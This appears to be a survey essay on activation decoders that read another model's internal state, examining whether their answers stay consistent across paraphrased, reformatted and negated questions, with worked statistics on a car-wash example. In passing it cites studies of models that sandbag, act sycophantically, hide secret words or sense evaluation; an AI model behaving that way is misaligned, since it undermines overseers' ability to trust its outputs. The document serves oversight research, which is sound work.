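# Consistency of activation-decoder answers across paraphrased and logically related questions

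## What an activation decoder does and what a faithful answer would be

An activation decoder is a language model that answers questions in plain language about the internal state of another language model. Researchers build decoders because that state is a long list of numbers nobody can read directly, and it can hold information that never appears in the model's output. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) used a decoder to recover secret words from models trained to hint at a word without ever writing it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how a related tool helped Anthropic audit its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release.

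A decoder's answer reads just as fluently when it is a guess. One way to check it without knowing the right answer is to ask about the same activations in several logically related ways and see whether the answers are consistent, meaning that they fit together. An answer is faithful if it states what the activations encode and the decoder gives it because they encode it. How strongly consistency indicates faithfulness is an open question. Researchers have run few consistency tests on decoders, mostly in 2026. Much of the case therefore rests on related methods and on argument.

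### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of (usually) several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors it receives, using attention to draw on earlier tokens, and adds the result to the vector at each position. Engineers call this running sum the residual stream. An activation here means the value of that sum at one token and one layer. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and uses these scores to choose one.

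*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) gives an example in which a user wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 meters away and asks, "Should I walk or drive?" The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. Qwen3-8B, an openly released model with 36 layers, recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. Suppose we stop the model just before it makes its recommendation. We want to know whether its activations at that point already carry information about whether it will recommend walking or driving.

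### One query from start to finish

Jo put this question to an activation oracle, a decoder that accepts any question about the activations it receives. The target model, which is the model under study, processes the user's message and whatever it has written so far. A program records the target model's activations at layer 18, halfway through the model, for a short run of tokens just before the recommendation. The decoder receives these activations but not the text.

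The decoder has a prompt of its own. In the layout that Karvonen and colleagues use, a query with five recorded vectors looks like this:

`Layer 18: ? ? ? ? ? Is the model going to say walk or drive?`

The five question marks after the layer number are placeholders. The decoder starts processing the prompt as it would any other text. After its second layer, the program steps in and changes the vector at each placeholder:

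$$\mathbf{h}_i' = \mathbf{h}_i + \lVert \mathbf{h}_i \rVert \cdot \frac{\mathbf{v}_i}{\lVert \mathbf{v}_i \rVert}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the decoder's own vector at the $i$-th placeholder, $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the $i$-th vector from the target model, the double bars denote a vector's length, and $\mathbf{h}_i'$ is the vector the decoder continues with. Dividing $\mathbf{v}_i$ by its length leaves only its direction, and multiplying by $\lVert \mathbf{h}_i \rVert$ gives it the same length as the decoder's vector. For example, if $\mathbf{h}_i = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, and $\mathbf{v}_i = (0, 20)$, the target's vector is rescaled to $(0, 5)$ and the sum is $(3, 9)$. A target vector of $(0, 200)$ would give the same sum, so any information in the length of the target's vector is lost.

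Karvonen and colleagues add the target's vector to the placeholder's because, when they tried overwriting, the decoder's vectors at those positions grew about 100,000-fold during training before they reached the injection point. Addition with matched lengths fixed this. Overwriting can also work, and their decoder for Claude Haiku 3.5 does it at the first layer.

The decoder then runs its remaining layers, scores "walk" and "drive", and produces an answer, say "walk". The difference between the two scores is the logit margin, and the decoder can produce the same word whether that margin is wide or narrow.

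Such an answer is about only one layer, and the choice of layer matters a lot. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) repeated the secret-word task on Qwen3.6-27B. The decoder named the word 41% of the time from activations at 75% of the model's depth, and 6% of the time from activations at 50%.

### What training makes familiar

The decoder is usually a copy of the target model with a small set of extra trainable weights, called an adapter. The training data determines which kinds of questions the decoder has been trained to answer.

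In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) introduced questions about system prompts, the standing instructions that shape a chatbot's behavior. They put an instruction such as "Imagine you are a pirate" before an ordinary request, recorded the activations, and trained a decoder to answer "How will the assistant speak?" with "Like a pirate". A decoder could get the answer simply by recovering the instruction's words from the activations recorded over them. For part of the data, they therefore withheld those activations and supplied only the ones from the request that followed, which still carry traces of the instruction through attention.

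Karvonen and colleagues kept this task and added two more, for about a million training examples in all:

| Task | Examples | Typical question | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts | 64,000 | "What is the assistant's tone?" | A phrase or sentence |
| Classification | 336,000 | "Is this sentiment positive?" | Yes or No |
| Nearby tokens | 600,000 | "Can you predict the previous 10 tokens that came before this?" | The tokens themselves |

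For each classification task, a language model wrote around 20 rewordings of the question, and the dataset holds roughly equal numbers of Yes and No answers. The decoder therefore gets some training on paraphrases, at least for sentiment, verb tense and a handful of similar properties. It is also trained to judge whether a second sentence is consistent with the text behind the activations, which is a logical relation between sentences rather than between its own answers. Training scores each answer separately against its label, and no term rewards the decoder for giving consistent answers to two questions about the same activations. If its answers are consistent on unfamiliar questions, that must come from something else, such as general language ability or an accurate reading of the activations.

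The walk-or-drive question only partly resembles the training tasks. System-prompt questions ask what the assistant will do, but none of the three tasks normally names two options and asks for one of them. Jo conjectures that a closed question is still closer to the training data than an open one such as "What answer is this model going to give?" The choice between such wordings can change the result a great deal.

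### Descriptions without a question

The natural language autoencoder (NLA) of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues drops the question altogether. It consists of two models. The verbalizer receives one activation inside a fixed prompt and writes a description, typically four or five short passages. The reconstructor receives only that description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training pushes down the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt vector:

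$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2\right], \quad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot \mid h)$$

where $h$ is the activation, $z$ is a description sampled from the verbalizer AV, and AR is the reconstructor. On a scale where 0 means doing no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 means perfect recovery, the trained pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8. Nothing in the objective requires the description to be readable, let alone true. Readability comes from a preliminary round of training on summaries that Claude wrote, plus a penalty for drifting away from that style.

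An NLA takes no question, so the consistency test doesn't apply to it directly, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later fine-tuned verbalizers into question-answering oracles. They also argue that an unprompted description is stronger evidence than an answer. If we ask an oracle whether the model took its user for a Russian speaker, the question already suggests that guess, and the walk-or-drive question includes both candidate answers. The argument seems right, but avoiding leading questions hasn't made NLA descriptions reliable. They contain false claims about the source text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat through training.

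### Three things "faithful" can mean

A decoder's answer can be true of the source text, true of the activation and caused by it, or true of the information the target model later uses. Researchers have called each of these properties faithfulness, but they differ in the car-wash case.

The claim "The user is asking how to get to a car wash" is true of the source text and can be checked against the transcript. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) distinguishes claims like this from claims whose truth the activation determines and from claims about the whole forward pass, meaning the model's entire computation on that input. A claim can be true of the text even though the activation has lost the detail. For example, the activation might preserve that the trip is short but not that the distance is 100 meters.

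For claims about the activation itself, Denamganaï offers an exact definition. An activation $h$ settles a claim if the claim is true of every forward pass that could have produced $h$:

$$A_h(h) = \bigcap \{A^{\text{proc}}(\pi') : \pi' \text{ produces } h\}$$

Here $\pi'$ ranges over forward passes, $A^{\text{proc}}(\pi')$ is the set of claims true of $\pi'$, and the intersection contains the claims true of all of them. If the same vector could occur both in a run leading to "walk" and in a run leading to "drive", it doesn't justify a definite answer either way. This definition is demanding, and real activations will often make one answer more likely without settling it. In practice, researchers instead use linear probes, simple classifiers fitted directly to activations, to test whether the information is there.

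But a true answer can still be unfaithful. A decoder that ignored its input and always answered "walk" would have matched Qwen3-8B's recommendation in 194 of Jo's 210 runs. The definition of faithfulness therefore also requires the decoder to give its answer because of what the activation encodes. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) applies a similar two-part standard to NLAs, asking whether each claim is true of the activation and whether it is grounded in it. Dingeto tests grounding by flipping the claim and checking whether the reconstruction gets worse, and explicitly sets aside what the model computes next.

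Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, focus on that later computation. They consider an explanation faithful when it correctly describes the role a state plays in producing the output. They cite an earlier experiment in which a model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When researchers replaced the model's internal "Texas" feature with one for California, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. Getting this kind of evidence requires changing the target model's state and observing how the output changes.

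An answer can meet one standard and fail the other. In six of the runs Jo probed, Qwen3-8B recommended driving, and in five of those six the decoder answered "walk" from activations just before the recommendation. "Walk" was wrong as a forecast of the output, but it may have been right as a report on the activation, if the model still favored walking at layer 18 and later computation overrode that. Jo suggests something close to this, though six runs can't establish it. The model's structure is another reason to keep the standards separate. As Denamganaï points out, the layers above a recorded activation also draw on other positions in the text, so a single activation doesn't determine what the model does next.

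The standard for judging consistency tests is the middle one, which requires an answer to be true of the activation and caused by it. The activations are the decoder's only evidence about the target model, and the test holds them fixed. The training standard is slightly different. The labels in all three of the oracle's training tasks come from text, so training rewards answers that are true of the source, whether or not the activation encodes the fact in question.

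In its summary of the oracle work, Anthropic imagines a target model that represents several clues about a user but has not combined them to conclude that the user is Irish. A sufficiently capable decoder might draw that conclusion itself. If the clues together establish the user's nationality, the answer "Irish" meets Denamganaï's definition, but it attributes to the target model an inference that the model never made. It probably makes sense to treat this as a borderline case and to report whether a decoder's answer concerns information present in the activations or a conclusion the model has reached.

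### Two other sources of an answer

A decoder can also produce a correct answer without reading anything that the target model worked out.

In text inversion, the decoder guesses the text near the activation and answers by reasoning from that text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls this the usual objection to reading activations in natural language, and describes the decoder as answering "without using the activation at all". That is a bit too strong, since the decoder needs the activation to recover the text, but it does not use anything the target model added to the text. The oracle's largest training task is predicting nearby tokens, which is the skill text inversion needs. Karvonen and colleagues gave more weight to examples with a single activation because text inversion can solve many of their classification questions when the decoder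 receives activations from the full text.

In the car-wash case, the decoder might infer from the vectors that someone is asking whether to walk or drive a short distance, and then answer the question itself. Since the decoder is an adapted copy of Qwen3-8B, it may well make the same mistake as the target model and answer "walk". The two answers would match, and no one could tell from a simple accuracy score whether the decoder had read its answer from the vectors or worked it out itself.

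The other source is the decoder's own background knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text that mentions a person called Alice and a question about her country of origin. The decoder may get only the name from the activations and fill in the country from what it learned in its own training. Li and colleagues use the term "privileged information" only for what we can learn by inspecting a model's internals but not by prompting it.

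A decoder can give a default answer even when the activations contain nothing relevant. Jo fed the oracle activations from unrelated prompts about philosophy, arithmetic, recipes and code, and asked the same walk-or-drive question. Of 23 clear answers, 19 were "drive". This neutral baseline shows that the decoder favors "drive" by default, so a "walk" answer carries some information about the activations and a "drive" answer carries little.

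### Fixed activations, varied questions

The consistency test keeps the recorded activations and the decoder fixed and changes only the question. In the layout above, the question comes after the placeholders. These models process text from left to right, so the vectors at the placeholder positions also stay the same whatever the question is. Only the decoder's processing after the placeholders can differ.

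If the answers report facts about one fixed state, logic restricts how they can combine. Denamganaï spells out the main restrictions: whatever follows from a true claim is also true, paraphrases stand or fall together, and exactly one of a claim and its negation is true. For the car wash this gives four kinds of check:

- "Will the model recommend walking?" and "Is the model going to advise the user to go on foot?" should get the same answer.
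- Yes to "The model will recommend walking" requires No to "It is not the case that the model will recommend walking".
- Yes to "The model will recommend walking" requires Yes to "The model will recommend some way of getting there".
- If the model is going to give a single recommendation, "walk" and "drive" can't both get a Yes. Both can get a No, and indeed six of Jo's 210 runs ended with no commitment either way.

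"The model expects not to recommend walking" is a stronger claim than "The model does not expect to recommend walking". If the model is undecided, only the second is true. An activation may also support neither a claim nor its negation. An accurate reply would say so, but Karvonen and colleagues did not train their oracles to express uncertainty.

Some current work already includes a small version of the consistency test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment, presents the two options in both orders, and examines the logit margin for each order and the mean of the two. Averaging is a sensible way to cancel a preference for whichever option comes last. A consistency test would instead compare the two margins, because their difference measures how much the answer depends on the order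 of the options.

The comparison must also account for chance, because a decoder that samples its answers at random can contradict itself when asked the same question twice. Torrielli and colleagues ask the same question twenty times and record the share of samples that give the most common answer, a quantity known as resampling agreement. Disagreement between two wordings means little unless it exceeds the disagreement among repeated samples of one wording.

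Asking the target model the reworded questions would change its activations, because each wording would become part of its input. A changed answer could then reflect a changed state. With recorded activations, the state stays the same, so a contradiction has to come from the question, the decoder or the sampling.

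## Rewording the question

The simplest consistency test asks a decoder the same question in several wordings and counts how often the answers agree. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test. Researchers have instead reported how changing the question affects a decoder's overall score, and several of their changes alter more than the wording.

Karvonen and colleagues came closest to measuring consistency across rewordings. They tested their oracles on seven classification tasks kept out of training, such as identifying the language of a sentence. Each task had 250 examples, and they asked about every example three times, with questions drawn at random. That gives 1,750 sets of three answers about the same activation, but they reported only accuracy. Anyone reusing the data would first have to separate rewordings from opposites, because a task's question pool can contain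 both. The sentiment task, for example, includes both "Is this sentiment positive?" and "Is this a negative review?"

### How to build a paraphrase test

A language model can write dozens of rewordings in seconds. The harder part is checking that they mean the same. Suppose the original question is "Will the model recommend walking?" These questions look close to it, but none of them is a paraphrase:

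- "Will the model mention walking?" A reply that recommends driving may mention walking in order to reject it.
- "Does the model prefer walking?" A model could lean towards one option and recommend the other.
- "Should the user walk?" This asks for the decoder's own advice.

One way to check that the wordings are equivalent is to give people, or a separate language model, the target model's full transcript and have them answer each wording. Their answers should always match. The transcripts should include awkward cases, such as a reply that recommends walking only in good weather, because near-paraphrases tend to get different answers in those cases. This check works for questions about what the model writes. For questions that a transcript can't settle, such as whether the model believes it is being evaluated, the tester has to argue from the meaning of the words.

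The tester holds fixed the activations, the decoding settings, and any instruction about the form of the answer, such as "Answer Yes or No". The tester records both the answer and the logit margin.

The basic score is $p_o$, the share of activations on which two wordings get the same answer. A decoder that nearly always gives one answer will do well on this without reading anything. If it answers "No" for 90% of activations under each wording, and the two sets of "No" answers are unrelated, the answers still match $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard agreement score, corrects for this:

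$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \quad p_e = p_A\,p_B + (1-p_A)(1-p_B)$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of "Yes" under wordings A and B, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. In the example, $p_o$ and $p_e$ are both 0.82, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. With more than two wordings, the tester can average over all pairs (ten pairs for five wordings).

The score depends on how it corrects for chance agreement. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* uses a different score, Gwet's AC1, to compare an automatic judge's labels with human ones. The judge and the humans agreed on 47 of 50 transcripts, for an AC1 of 0.89. AC1 estimates chance agreement as $2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the average share of "Yes", and this stays small when one answer dominates. That is convenient for labels of a rare property, but our 90% "No" decoder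 would get an AC1 of 0.78 even though its two sets of answers are unrelated. Kappa seems the better choice for decoders. It becomes erratic when almost all answers are the same and is undefined when all are, so the tester should pick activations for which "Yes" is right about half the time.

Free-text answers are harder to score because someone has to decide whether two of them match, and a vague answer matches almost anything. In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) ran 77 queries about mathematics, physics and logic problems on an oracle for Qwen3-32B. A judge model classed 49.4% of the answers as vague or generic. Two such answers would count as agreement but provide very little information.

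A rewording can also change the answers without much changing what the decoder detects. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) asked the original Qwen3-8B oracle whether a model was being sycophantic, or telling the user what they wanted to hear. Accuracy was 0.50, which is chance level, because the oracle often answers "No" by default. When they ranked the cases by logit margin, the AUC was 0.83, meaning that a randomly chosen sycophantic case has an 83% chance of getting a higher "Yes" margin than a randomly chosen honest one. They also found that AUC varies much less with phrasing than accuracy does.

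If that holds generally, many rewordings shift all the margins up or down together. The decoder then switches from "No" to "Yes" at a different point but ranks the activations in roughly the same order. The answers would agree poorly even though the margins correlate well, so a paraphrase test should report both agreement and correlation. However, Bauer and colleagues compared scores over whole datasets, and AUC can stay steady even when individual cases move a lot in the ranking.

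### Separating wording from sampling noise

Sampling many answers to each wording shows how much of the disagreement between wordings is due to chance. Suppose the decoder answers "walk" with probability $p_A$ under wording A and $p_B$ under wording B. Two answers sampled under wording A disagree with probability $2p_A(1-p_A)$, and likewise for B. One answer from each wording disagrees with the other with probability $p_A(1-p_B) + p_B(1-p_A)$. Subtracting the average disagreement within a wording from the disagreement between wordings leaves $(p_A - p_B)^2$.

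The table shows three invented activations, with 20 samples per wording:

| Activation | "Walk" under A | "Walk" under B | Disagreement within a wording | Disagreement between wordings | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 18 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.49 |

On activation 2, a tester who asked each wording once would see a contradiction almost half the time and might blame the wording. But the wording has no effect there, and the answers vary just as much when the same wording is repeated. On activation 3, the wording strongly affects the answer. Small excesses may only reflect sampling noise, which with 20 samples per wording would produce an average excess of about 0.02 on a case like activation 2.

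Greedy decoding, which always takes the highest-scoring token, removes sampling noise, but a trivial change to the prompt can still flip the answer if "walk" and "drive" have nearly equal scores. This is another reason to record the margin.

Robotics offers a precedent for repeating each wording. *Rephrase Before You Act* (2026) tested models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, with 50 attempts per phrasing on one set of tasks. One model succeeded in every attempt at "fire up the stove" but in only 6% of attempts at "turn on the stove", a gap too large to plausibly be luck. The researchers were searching for large swings, so this example is extreme. They also removed eight sets of phrasings that were ambiguous in the scene the robot faced, which serves the same purpose as checking that reworded questions mean the same thing.

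The number of wordings matters as well as the number of samples. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) treats wording as a separate source of error and estimates it as the standard deviation of the effect across wordings, divided by $\sqrt{k}$ for $k$ wordings. Suppose a decoder's hit rate varies across wordings with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The standard error of the average hit rate due to wording is then 10 points with four wordings and 5 points with sixteen. Taking more samples of the same four wordings would not reduce the 10-point error.

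### Three questions about the car wash

The largest reported effect of a changed question on a decoder comes from Jo's car-wash experiment. Jo selected 22 of the 210 Qwen3-8B runs to read with the oracle, 16 in which the model recommended walking and 6 in which it recommended driving.

Before trying to read a recommendation in advance, Jo ran a positive control, a case where the right answer is known to be readable. The oracle received activations from the opening tokens of the recommendation itself, so it only had to recover what the model had just written. The oracle could pass by text inversion alone, which is acceptable because the control only tests whether the question works at all. Jo set a pass mark of roughly 10 of the 16 walking runs before comparing questions.

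The first question was "What answer is this model going to give?" It failed with all three ways Jo supplied the activations. The oracle got 3 of 16 right from single vectors, 3 of 16 by majority vote over five tokens, and 2 of 16 from the whole span at once. Voting didn't help because the failures were systematic. In 10 of the 16 runs, at least four of the five votes were "no answer".

Jo then kept the activations, positions and injection method fixed and changed only the question:

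| Question | Hits |
|---|---|
| "What answer is this model going to give?" | 2 of 16 |
| "What is the model recommending?" | 7 of 16 |
| "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" | 11 of 16 |

Decoding was greedy throughout, so sampling noise can't explain the differences. Jo reports only totals, not run-by-run results, but going from 2 hits to 11 means that at least nine of the 16 runs changed from a miss to a hit. A sign test on the paired runs gives a p-value between 0.004 and 0.022, depending on how many runs were hits both times. The smaller steps, from 2 to 7 and from 7 to 11, could each be chance.

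The totals also imply that "What answer is this model going to give?" and the walk-or-drive question had the same outcome, hit or miss, in at most 7 of the 16 runs. But a miss is not always a contradiction, because a decoder that gives no answer to an open question and "walk" to a closed one hasn't asserted two incompatible things.

All 16 correct answers were "walk", so a wording that biased the oracle towards "walk" would also have passed the control. The neutral baseline rules this out for the closed question, where the oracle's default was "drive", in 19 of 23 clear answers. In the other half of the control, the six driving runs, the oracle answered "drive" three times. Given its default, this is no evidence that it can read "drive". Jo ran the baseline only for the closed question, so we don't know the oracle's defaults for the two open ones.

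Jo then asked the closed question about activations just before the recommendation. The oracle answered "walk" in 15 of 22 runs (68%), against 17% in the neutral baseline. Simply recovering the tokens under the activations does not explain this, because five of the eight spans before the recommendation that contained "drive" or "driving" but not "walk" still produced "walk". The wider context did matter, since the answer was "walk" 12 times out of 13 where the 25 tokens on either side named only walking. If Jo had asked only the open question, the natural conclusion would have been that layer 18 held no readable recommendation.

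The experiment used one 8-billion-parameter model, one task and one layer. Jo also chose the runs by a fixed rule that favored those in which a simple text-matching program could locate the recommendation. The experiment therefore shows that changing the question can make a decoder fail or succeed on the same activations, but not how often this happens.

### Rewordings of Anthropic's oracles

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues noticed a milder version of the problem when they turned NLA verbalizers for Claude Opus 4.6 into question-answering oracles. Their evaluation scores shifted by about 10% in either direction under what they call simple rewordings. For example, in a test about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately gives a worse answer than it could, they compared "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?"

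A change in the total score is a poor measure of agreement. If the score on 100 cases rises from 60 to 70, ten answers may have changed, all from wrong to right, or 50 may have changed, 30 for the better and 20 for the worse. Kappa would be very different in the two situations, and it could be poor even if the score stayed the same. The 10% figure is therefore only the minimum share of answers that changed.

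### Paraphrase, format and content

"Rewording" is also a doubtful name for what these researchers did. A paraphrase keeps the meaning of the question and the form of the answer. A format change keeps the question about the same fact but alters how the decoder may answer, for example by listing options or asking for one word. A content change makes the question about a different fact.

By this standard, the two sandbagging questions are not paraphrases. If the assistant gave a poor answer because it had instructions to hide its ability, a perfectly faithful decoder would correctly answer "It was told to" to the "why" question and "No" to the question about ethical concern. The second question also names a motive, so a decoder can answer yes or no without having found that motive in the activations.

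Jo's walk-or-drive question mainly changes the format. It supplies the two possible answers, so the decoder is given the subject, how to travel, and only has to compare the options. "What answer is this model going to give?" and "What is the model recommending?" are closer to each other, but not identical. The activations in the control came from a recommendation that the model had already begun, so a question about what it was "going to" do might seem to be about what came after it. That can't be the whole explanation, because the walk-or-drive question also says "going to", and it passed.

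| Study | What changed | Kind of change | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and colleagues, held-out tasks | Three random questions per example | Mostly paraphrase | Accuracy only |
| Bauer and colleagues | Phrasing of yes-or-no questions | Not specified | AUC steadier than accuracy |
| Jo | "Going to give" to "recommending" | Near-paraphrase | 2 to 7 hits of 16 |
| Jo | "Recommending" to "walk or drive" | Format | 7 to 11 hits of 16 |
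| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | "Why" to "out of ethical concern" | Format and content | Shifts of about 10% |
| *A Model Organism* | Order of options, forced-answer prefix | Format | Best of 18 readouts only |

Different answers show that a decoder is inconsistent only if the questions are paraphrases of each other. The strongest results in the table come from changes of format, where the answers may differ only because one form of question was easier. There is therefore good evidence that decoders are sensitive to the question, but still little evidence that they are sensitive to how it is worded.

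### Why some wordings fail

Jo blames the training data, which resembles closed questions more than open ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise suspect their training recipe, which used a single, narrow set of questions and answers.

A result from Karvonen and colleagues fits this account. They fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people, then questioned the models directly, without a decoder. The models answered open questions such as "What is Maria Silva's favorite sport?" correctly more than 80% of the time. On yes-or-no versions, such as "Is Maria Silva's favorite sport hockey?", they were right about 55% of the time, close to chance. The open questions were also the form that matched the training. If closed questions were simply easier, the models should have done better on the yes-or-no versions.

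Training data does affect oracles in other ways. Bauer and colleagues argue that the system-prompt questions in the standard recipe are often about details that are hard to retrieve from the activations, which would teach a decoder to guess or stay vague. Replacing only that dataset with questions about the target model's reasoning raised the average score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. They did not measure whether the new oracle was more consistent across wordings.

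Decoders may also inherit the problem from the language models they are built on. *AfriSyCo* (2026) measured how often ordinary models adopt an answer that the prompt endorses. With a prompt in Twi, a language of Ghana, Qwen3-8B chose the endorsed answer in 70.8% of 48 cases. When the prompt was paraphrased, it did so in 4.2%. Jo's oracle is an adapted copy of the same model. The comparison is loose because the test involved no injected activations and the paraphrase may have changed the prompt's meaning, a possibility the paper treats as serious.

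A fairly small experiment could separate the effect of unfamiliar wording from the effect of missing options. It would use four questions about the same activations: an open question and a two-option question in the style of the training data, and one of each in an unusual style. If Jo is right about the training data, style should affect the answers even when the options stay the same.

### A positive control for every wording

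Whatever the cause, Jo concludes that a negative result from an oracle is uninformative unless the same wording has passed a positive control. In a paraphrase test, each wording therefore needs its own control. If one wording works and another has never worked on anything, their disagreement shows that the second question is broken and isn't evidence about the activations.

The tester would first collect activations whose content is known, either because the model has just written the answer or because a linear probe recovers it. These cases should cover both possible answers, which Jo's control could not do. The tester sets a pass mark, tries every wording, and drops those that fail. Each remaining wording gets its own neutral baseline, since changing the wording may change the decoder's default answer. The tester then measures agreement on different activations. The control also exposes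 decoders that ignore the question, which would otherwise get perfect agreement. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that oracles that had first been trained on millions of token-prediction examples ignored the question on one evaluation and tried to reproduce the preceding tokens.

Dropping the wordings that fail makes the decoder look more consistent than a user would find it, so the results should include the number dropped. Choosing the single best wording is even riskier. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two prompts for each secret-keeping task and reported the one that did better on a validation set. *A Model Organism* reports that the best of 18 methods of questioning its oracle reached a median AUC of 0.632, where 0.5 is chance. With the oracle's adapter switched off, the same method scored 0.362, but the best of the 18 scored 0.580. Most of the apparent difference between the trained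 oracle and the untrained model therefore came from being able to choose the method.

Passing a control on one subject doesn't guarantee that a question's wording works for another. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on activations from models each hiding a secret word. On the models trained most heavily to give hints, the ordinary oracle named the word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret named it 71% of the time, and oracles trained on a model with the same secret only 35%. Linear probes could still find the missing word inside the oracle that failed to name it. An oracle like this could pass a control that uses "moon" and fail on "leaf" with the same question, so the control cases should be about the same thing as the question under test.

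## Negated questions and the habit of answering No

A decoder that answers "No" to every question is perfectly consistent across paraphrases but inconsistent on every negated pair. For example, "Will the model recommend walking?" and "Is it false that the model will recommend walking?" should get opposite answers, but this decoder answers "No" to both.

The constraint can also cover probabilities. For a question $Q$ and its negation $\neg Q$, asked about the same activation,

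$$P(\text{Yes} \mid Q) + P(\text{Yes} \mid \neg Q) = 1$$

The violation $V$ is the sum of the decoder's probabilities of "Yes" to a question and to its negation, minus 1. It is 0 for a consistent decoder, including one that is unsure and gives 0.5 both times. It is −1 for a decoder that is certain of "No" both times and +1 for one that is certain of "Yes" both times. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published measurements of $V$ for an activation decoder. Researchers have measured how often decoders default to "No", a habit that makes violations likely, and have studied negation in ordinary language models.

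If "Yes" and "No" are the only possible answers, the logit margin $d$ gives $P(\text{Yes}) = \sigma(d) = 1/(1+e^{-d})$, so a margin of 0 gives 0.5 and a margin of 2 gives 0.88. A decoder free to answer in any words could put much of its probability on words like "The" or "Maybe". The "Yes" probabilities for a question and its negation would then both be low, and their sum would fall below 1 without any contradiction. *Telling FIBS* (2026) shows one way to prevent this. The researchers asked an oracle whether an assistant had responded truthfully, offered A for "Yes" and B for "No", and started the oracle's reply with "The answer is". A and B together received at least 99.7% of the probability every time.

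### A fixed pull towards "No"

A simple model explains how a decoder can read an activation correctly and still contradict itself. Let $m$ be the activation's contribution to the margin, positive if it supports "Yes" to the plain question. Negating the question reverses this contribution. Let $b$ be a fixed pull towards "No" that applies to both questions. Then

$$d_Q = m - b, \qquad d_{\neg Q} = -m - b$$

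Suppose $b = 2$ and the activation weakly favors walking, with $m = 1$. The margins are −1 and −3, so the decoder answers "No" to both questions. If the activation weakly favors driving, with $m = -1$, the margins are −3 and −1, and the decoder again answers "No" twice. The answers are identical in the two cases, but the margins are not. Half their difference cancels the pull, and half their sum cancels the activation's contribution:

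$$\frac{d_Q - d_{\neg Q}}{2} = m, \qquad \frac{d_Q + d_{\neg Q}}{2} = -b$$

Half the difference is $(-1 + 3)/2 = 1$ when $m = 1$ and $(-3 + 1)/2 = -1$ when $m = -1$, so it equals $m$ in both cases.

The table keeps $b$ at 2 and varies $m$:

| $m$ | Margins (plain, negated) | Answers | Sum of "Yes" probabilities | $V$ | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2, −6 | Yes, No | 0.88 | −0.12 | 4 |
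| 1 | −1, −3 | No, No | 0.32 | −0.68 | 1 |
| 0 | −2, −2 | No, No | 0.24 | −0.76 | 0 |
| −1 | −3, −1 | No, No | 0.32 | −0.68 | −1 |
| −4 | −6, 2 | No, Yes | 0.88 | −0.12 | −4 |

The violation is the same for $m$ and $-m$, because changing the sign swaps the two margins without changing their sum. We therefore can't tell from the size of the violation which answer is right, but it does set a minimum on how wrong the pair of answers must be.

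The violation isn't a good measure of the pull either. The pull is 2 in every row, yet $V$ shrinks from −0.76 to −0.12 as the activation contributes more. The decoder contradicts itself outright only when $m$ is smaller than $b$ in absolute value. A tester will therefore find the same decoder fairly consistent on easy activations and often contradictory on hard ones. Half the sum of the margins gives the pull.

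Indirect evidence suggests that language models behave in roughly this way. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked ten frontier models whether they approved of a course of action in a moral dilemma and, separately, whether they opposed it. Huang's measure of bias for such a pair equals $V$. A model's two answers were compatible when it had a settled view, but near its point of indecision they conflicted in a consistent direction, as in the table. Huang also fits a curve of the same form, which helps to distinguish a robust model from one that faced few dilemmas near its point of indecision. GPT-5.4-mini showed almost no bias from the answer word even though 17 of the 18 dilemmas fell near that point. Gemini 3 Flash also looked unbiased on average, but only three dilemmas fell near its point of indecision.

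### What the pull does to accuracy

Bauer and colleagues found that Qwen-based oracles defaulted to "No" on several tasks. A constant bias toward "No" would explain why accuracy on their sycophancy task was only 0.50 while AUC was 0.83.

AUC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. To draw the curve, the tester moves the cutoff between "Yes" and "No" from the highest margin to the lowest and, at each cutoff, plots the share of sycophantic cases that get a "Yes" against the share of honest cases that get one.

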